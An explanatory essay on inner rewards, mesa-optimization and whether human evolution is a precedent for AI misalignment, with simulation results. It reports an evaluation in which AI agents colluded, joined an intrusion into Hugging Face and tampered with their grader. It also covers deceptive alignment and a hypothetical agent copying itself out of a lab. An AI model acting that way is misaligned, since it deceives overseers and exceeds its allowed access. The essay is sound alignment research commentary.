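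In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope says that he rejects evolution as a guide to sudden jumps in ability and to other aspects of AI development. This seems too strong for inner rewards. When an experimenter wipes the learner and keeps only its reward, selection can act on that reward for the same reason as in nature, although most commercial training doesn't work this way.

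### Why an inner reward would be a proxy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for the second dispute. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on a standard represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search through possibilities.

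Training is the *base optimizer*, and the score it uses is the *base objective*. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal standard is its *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers want.

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights. A network that learned from an inner reward that nobody designed would therefore be a mesa-optimizer, with the inner reward as its mesa-objective. But a mesa-optimizer need not have an inner reward, since it might search through plans for one that wins the game and learn nothing from the result.

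Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in these mazes, so the agent could learn either objective. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to reach doors would go to a door, while one that had learned to reach red things would go to the furniture. They call the second agent *pseudo-aligned* because its objective matches the base objective only on the training data.

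*IABIED Book Review* (2026) describes an experiment in the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got it. This shows a mismatch in behavior, but it isn't evidence of an inner reward, because an agent that had only learned to run to the right would do the same.

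Ambiguity is only one reason the inner and outer rewards can differ. The hungry-thirsty agents did better with a penalty for thirst, even though thirst itself did not reduce fitness. An inner reward can therefore agree with the outer one either by rating events the same way or by leading agents to score well on the outer reward. The best inner reward for a limited learner often does only the latter.

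What an agent learns to value can also differ from its inner reward, a gap that Byrnes calls "inner misalignment" in *Reward Function Design*. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward circuitry would rate the drug as good. Some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. Avoiding the drug probably serves fitness better than following the inner reward would, so a mismatch between values and inner reward can partly correct the mismatch between inner reward and fitness.

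### Whether humans are a case of failure

Hubinger and colleagues used humans as an example of misalignment with evolution, since people can decide not to have children. In a footnote, they called the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They did not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny, but others have since relied on it more heavily.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine two aliens trying to predict what humans will want. One expects them to care only about spreading their genes. The other correctly predicts that they will value tasty food, sex and other things that used to help spread genes for their own sake. People now eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception. *IABIED Book Review* reports the book's conclusion that an AI's preferences will be practically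 impossible to predict and almost certainly at odds with human ones, however it was trained.

The example remains popular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) calls humans a famous case of the problem because evolution optimized them for leaving offspring, but they pursue pleasure, love and curiosity.

The sucralose example shows that an inner reward can differ from the outer one, but not how often this happens or how much harm follows. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments for those points. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, a character called Simplicia objects that people routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes the worry about alien drives seriously but treats it as less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

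Jacob Cannell thinks the human example suggests that the two rewards would agree. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually made animals abandon reproduction, he argues, we should find traces of intelligent species that died out, such as the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or ruined cities built by early relatives of elephants.

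Cannell's critics reply that selection favors genes for becoming more common relative to their rivals, not for increasing the species' numbers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 percent more offspring than other animals, but its spread also reduces everyone's offspring, by half once every animal carries it. Carriers have the advantage at every stage, so the gene takes over. The average animal then has 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as many offspring as before. Cannell answers that groups with such genes tend to lose to other groups, and that organisms have evolved defenses against selfish genes. His critics accept that both happen but think selection within a population is far stronger than selection between groups.

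Many people clearly fail by the critics' measure, since they could have more children and knowingly choose not to. Humans have done extremely well so far by Cannell's measure, but his evidence from missing ruins is thin, because only one known species has built cities and reliable modern contraception is only a few generations old. One commenter put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. If some people inherit a stronger desire for children, selection could eventually reverse the decline in fertility, but it would take many generations.

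Another view is that fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and was never itself a target. When factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, selection favored dark color, and when the air got cleaner, it favored light color again. Humans have evolved many separate desires, including for sex, children and status, and they still pursue them. A designer who always rewards the same thing might therefore get a closer match between the inner and outer rewards than evolution did.

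But both moth colors spread because they helped moths survive and reproduce, so the underlying criterion stayed the same. Similarly, when programs learn a game by playing against themselves, a tactic works for a while and then stops working, although the goal is always to win. Experiments by Singh and colleagues also count against the hopeful conclusion that the inner and outer rewards would agree. The fitness score in those experiments was explicit and never changed, yet the best inner reward still assigned value to different events than the score did.

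### Copying how people acquire values

Pope has a different objection to the human example. In a typical AI failure, one trained system moves from familiar conditions to new ones. Ancient hunter-gatherers and people alive today have similar reward circuitry but learned from different experiences, so Pope calls them separate training runs, not one system that moved from hunter-gatherer life to cities.

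This is a good reason not to treat sucralose and CoinRun as the same kind of failure. But an AI system with an inner reward would also keep learning in whatever environment it was in, so the human case is still a fairly close precedent for it.

Pope and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, think the step from a person's reward circuitry to that person's values is more informative. A child whose sugar reward fires mostly while eating lollipops comes to like lollipops. If the child had mostly eaten chocolate, the same circuit would have produced a taste for chocolate. Most people don't end up wanting the reward signal itself, and many would refuse a device that stimulated it directly. On this account, human values develop from fairly simple circuits and a lot of experience, and designers who understood the process could reproduce the important parts in a machine without rerunning evolution.

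The process does not reliably produce kindness, since people vary widely in how they treat each other. A machine would also have a different body, upbringing and learning algorithm, and nobody knows which of these can change without changing the result. Pope says that human learning isn't very informative about AI, but is much more informative than evolution.

Byrnes also wants researchers to study human social instincts, but he thinks most AI reward functions, unlike the brain's, cannot respond to thoughts alone. A person may realize an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, and Byrnes argues that the brain issues a reward at that moment, prompted only by the thought. Most AI reward functions depend on outward behavior, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn the difference. Copying human instincts would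 therefore require a reward function that could respond to some of the agent's thoughts.

This plan relies on designers choosing the reward. If a reward arose inside a network that had no reward module, the designers would first have to find it.

### What the simulations say about agreement

The experiments with evolved and learned rewards test both sides' claims on a small scale.

| Inner reward | How well it served the outer goal | What happened in other conditions |
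|---|---|---|
| Reward for food (Kanagawa and Doya) | Became positive in all five runs of the standard world | Barely evolved where food was plentiful |
| Reward for being near pitfalls (Kanagawa and Doya) | Positive in all five surviving populations, although pitfalls drained energy | Not tested |
| Fixed reward for useless coins (Bailey) | Did little harm while coins were scarce | All 40 populations of learning agents died out as coins multiplied |
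| Reward for coins that mothers could revise (Bailey) | Fell as coins multiplied | 27 of 46 populations survived |
| Learned reward for exploring and returning (Zheng and colleagues) | Led agents to the goal | Still worked when the controls were reversed |
| Copy of a caregiver's reward, from little data (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner) | Contained errors | Once the caregiver left, inner reward rose while visits to the right square fell |

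Agreement was closest where mistakes were expensive, as with the reward for food. The misplaced liking for pitfalls lasted because agents could survive it.

Bailey's coin experiment is the closest parallel to the dispute about humans. With fixed rewards, the agents got better at collecting something useless, as Yudkowsky would predict. When rewards could change between generations, the result was closer to Cannell's view. Whether an inner reward stays useful therefore depends partly on whether the outer loop is still running and can adjust the reward quickly enough. For humans, contraception and sucralose arrived much faster than selection can respond.

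AI developers have a faster outer loop than nature. They can test a system in many situations before releasing it and retrain it when they find a problem. This helps only if they can see the problem and still correct it. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that plans to copy itself out of the laboratory. A reward function can correct how the agent rates the plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late.

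The simulations also leave out a danger that Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. A system that understood its training might behave well to keep training from changing its own objective. None of the simulated agents knew that an outer loop existed, so we can't infer from their results how often this would happen.

A system can also follow its outer reward too closely. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents each received a cybersecurity task. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. Pursuit of the outer score could explain this behavior without an inner reward,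 though Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't reveal how the agents acquired the behavior.

Their own model gives another reason why selection may not favor the choice most likely to make an individual succeed. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards completing the task, and in the rest it rewards following the rule. It rewards the same choice for every copy in a generation, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. If each successful copy leaves three new ones, the results are as follows.

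| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that one copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50-fold |
| 80% | 68% | 1.82-fold |
| 95% | 77% | 1.58-fold |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction |

Always choosing the task gives each copy its best chance of success, but the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. An inner reward that taught every agent to maximize its own chance of success would therefore lead to extinction here. The population grows fastest when the share of copies making each choice matches how often that choice is rewarded. This result depends on the environment rewarding the same choice for every copy at once, and the best mixture can change if it doesn't.

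In the same model, an agent can learn the right balance by counting which choice the environment rewards. Suppose it has seen good conduct rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times. If it then trains where only the task is rewarded, it becomes equally likely to choose either after 80 more experiences. An agent with ten times as much earlier experience, in the same proportions, would need 800. Violations can increase long before that point, and an agent with limited memory changes sooner.

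Like V(C) in the toy game, what this agent has learned fades because it depends on rewards that the environment supplies. Brennan and colleagues also consider building the rule in as a fixed prohibition. Later training cannot weaken such a prohibition, but experience cannot correct it if the designers got the rule wrong.
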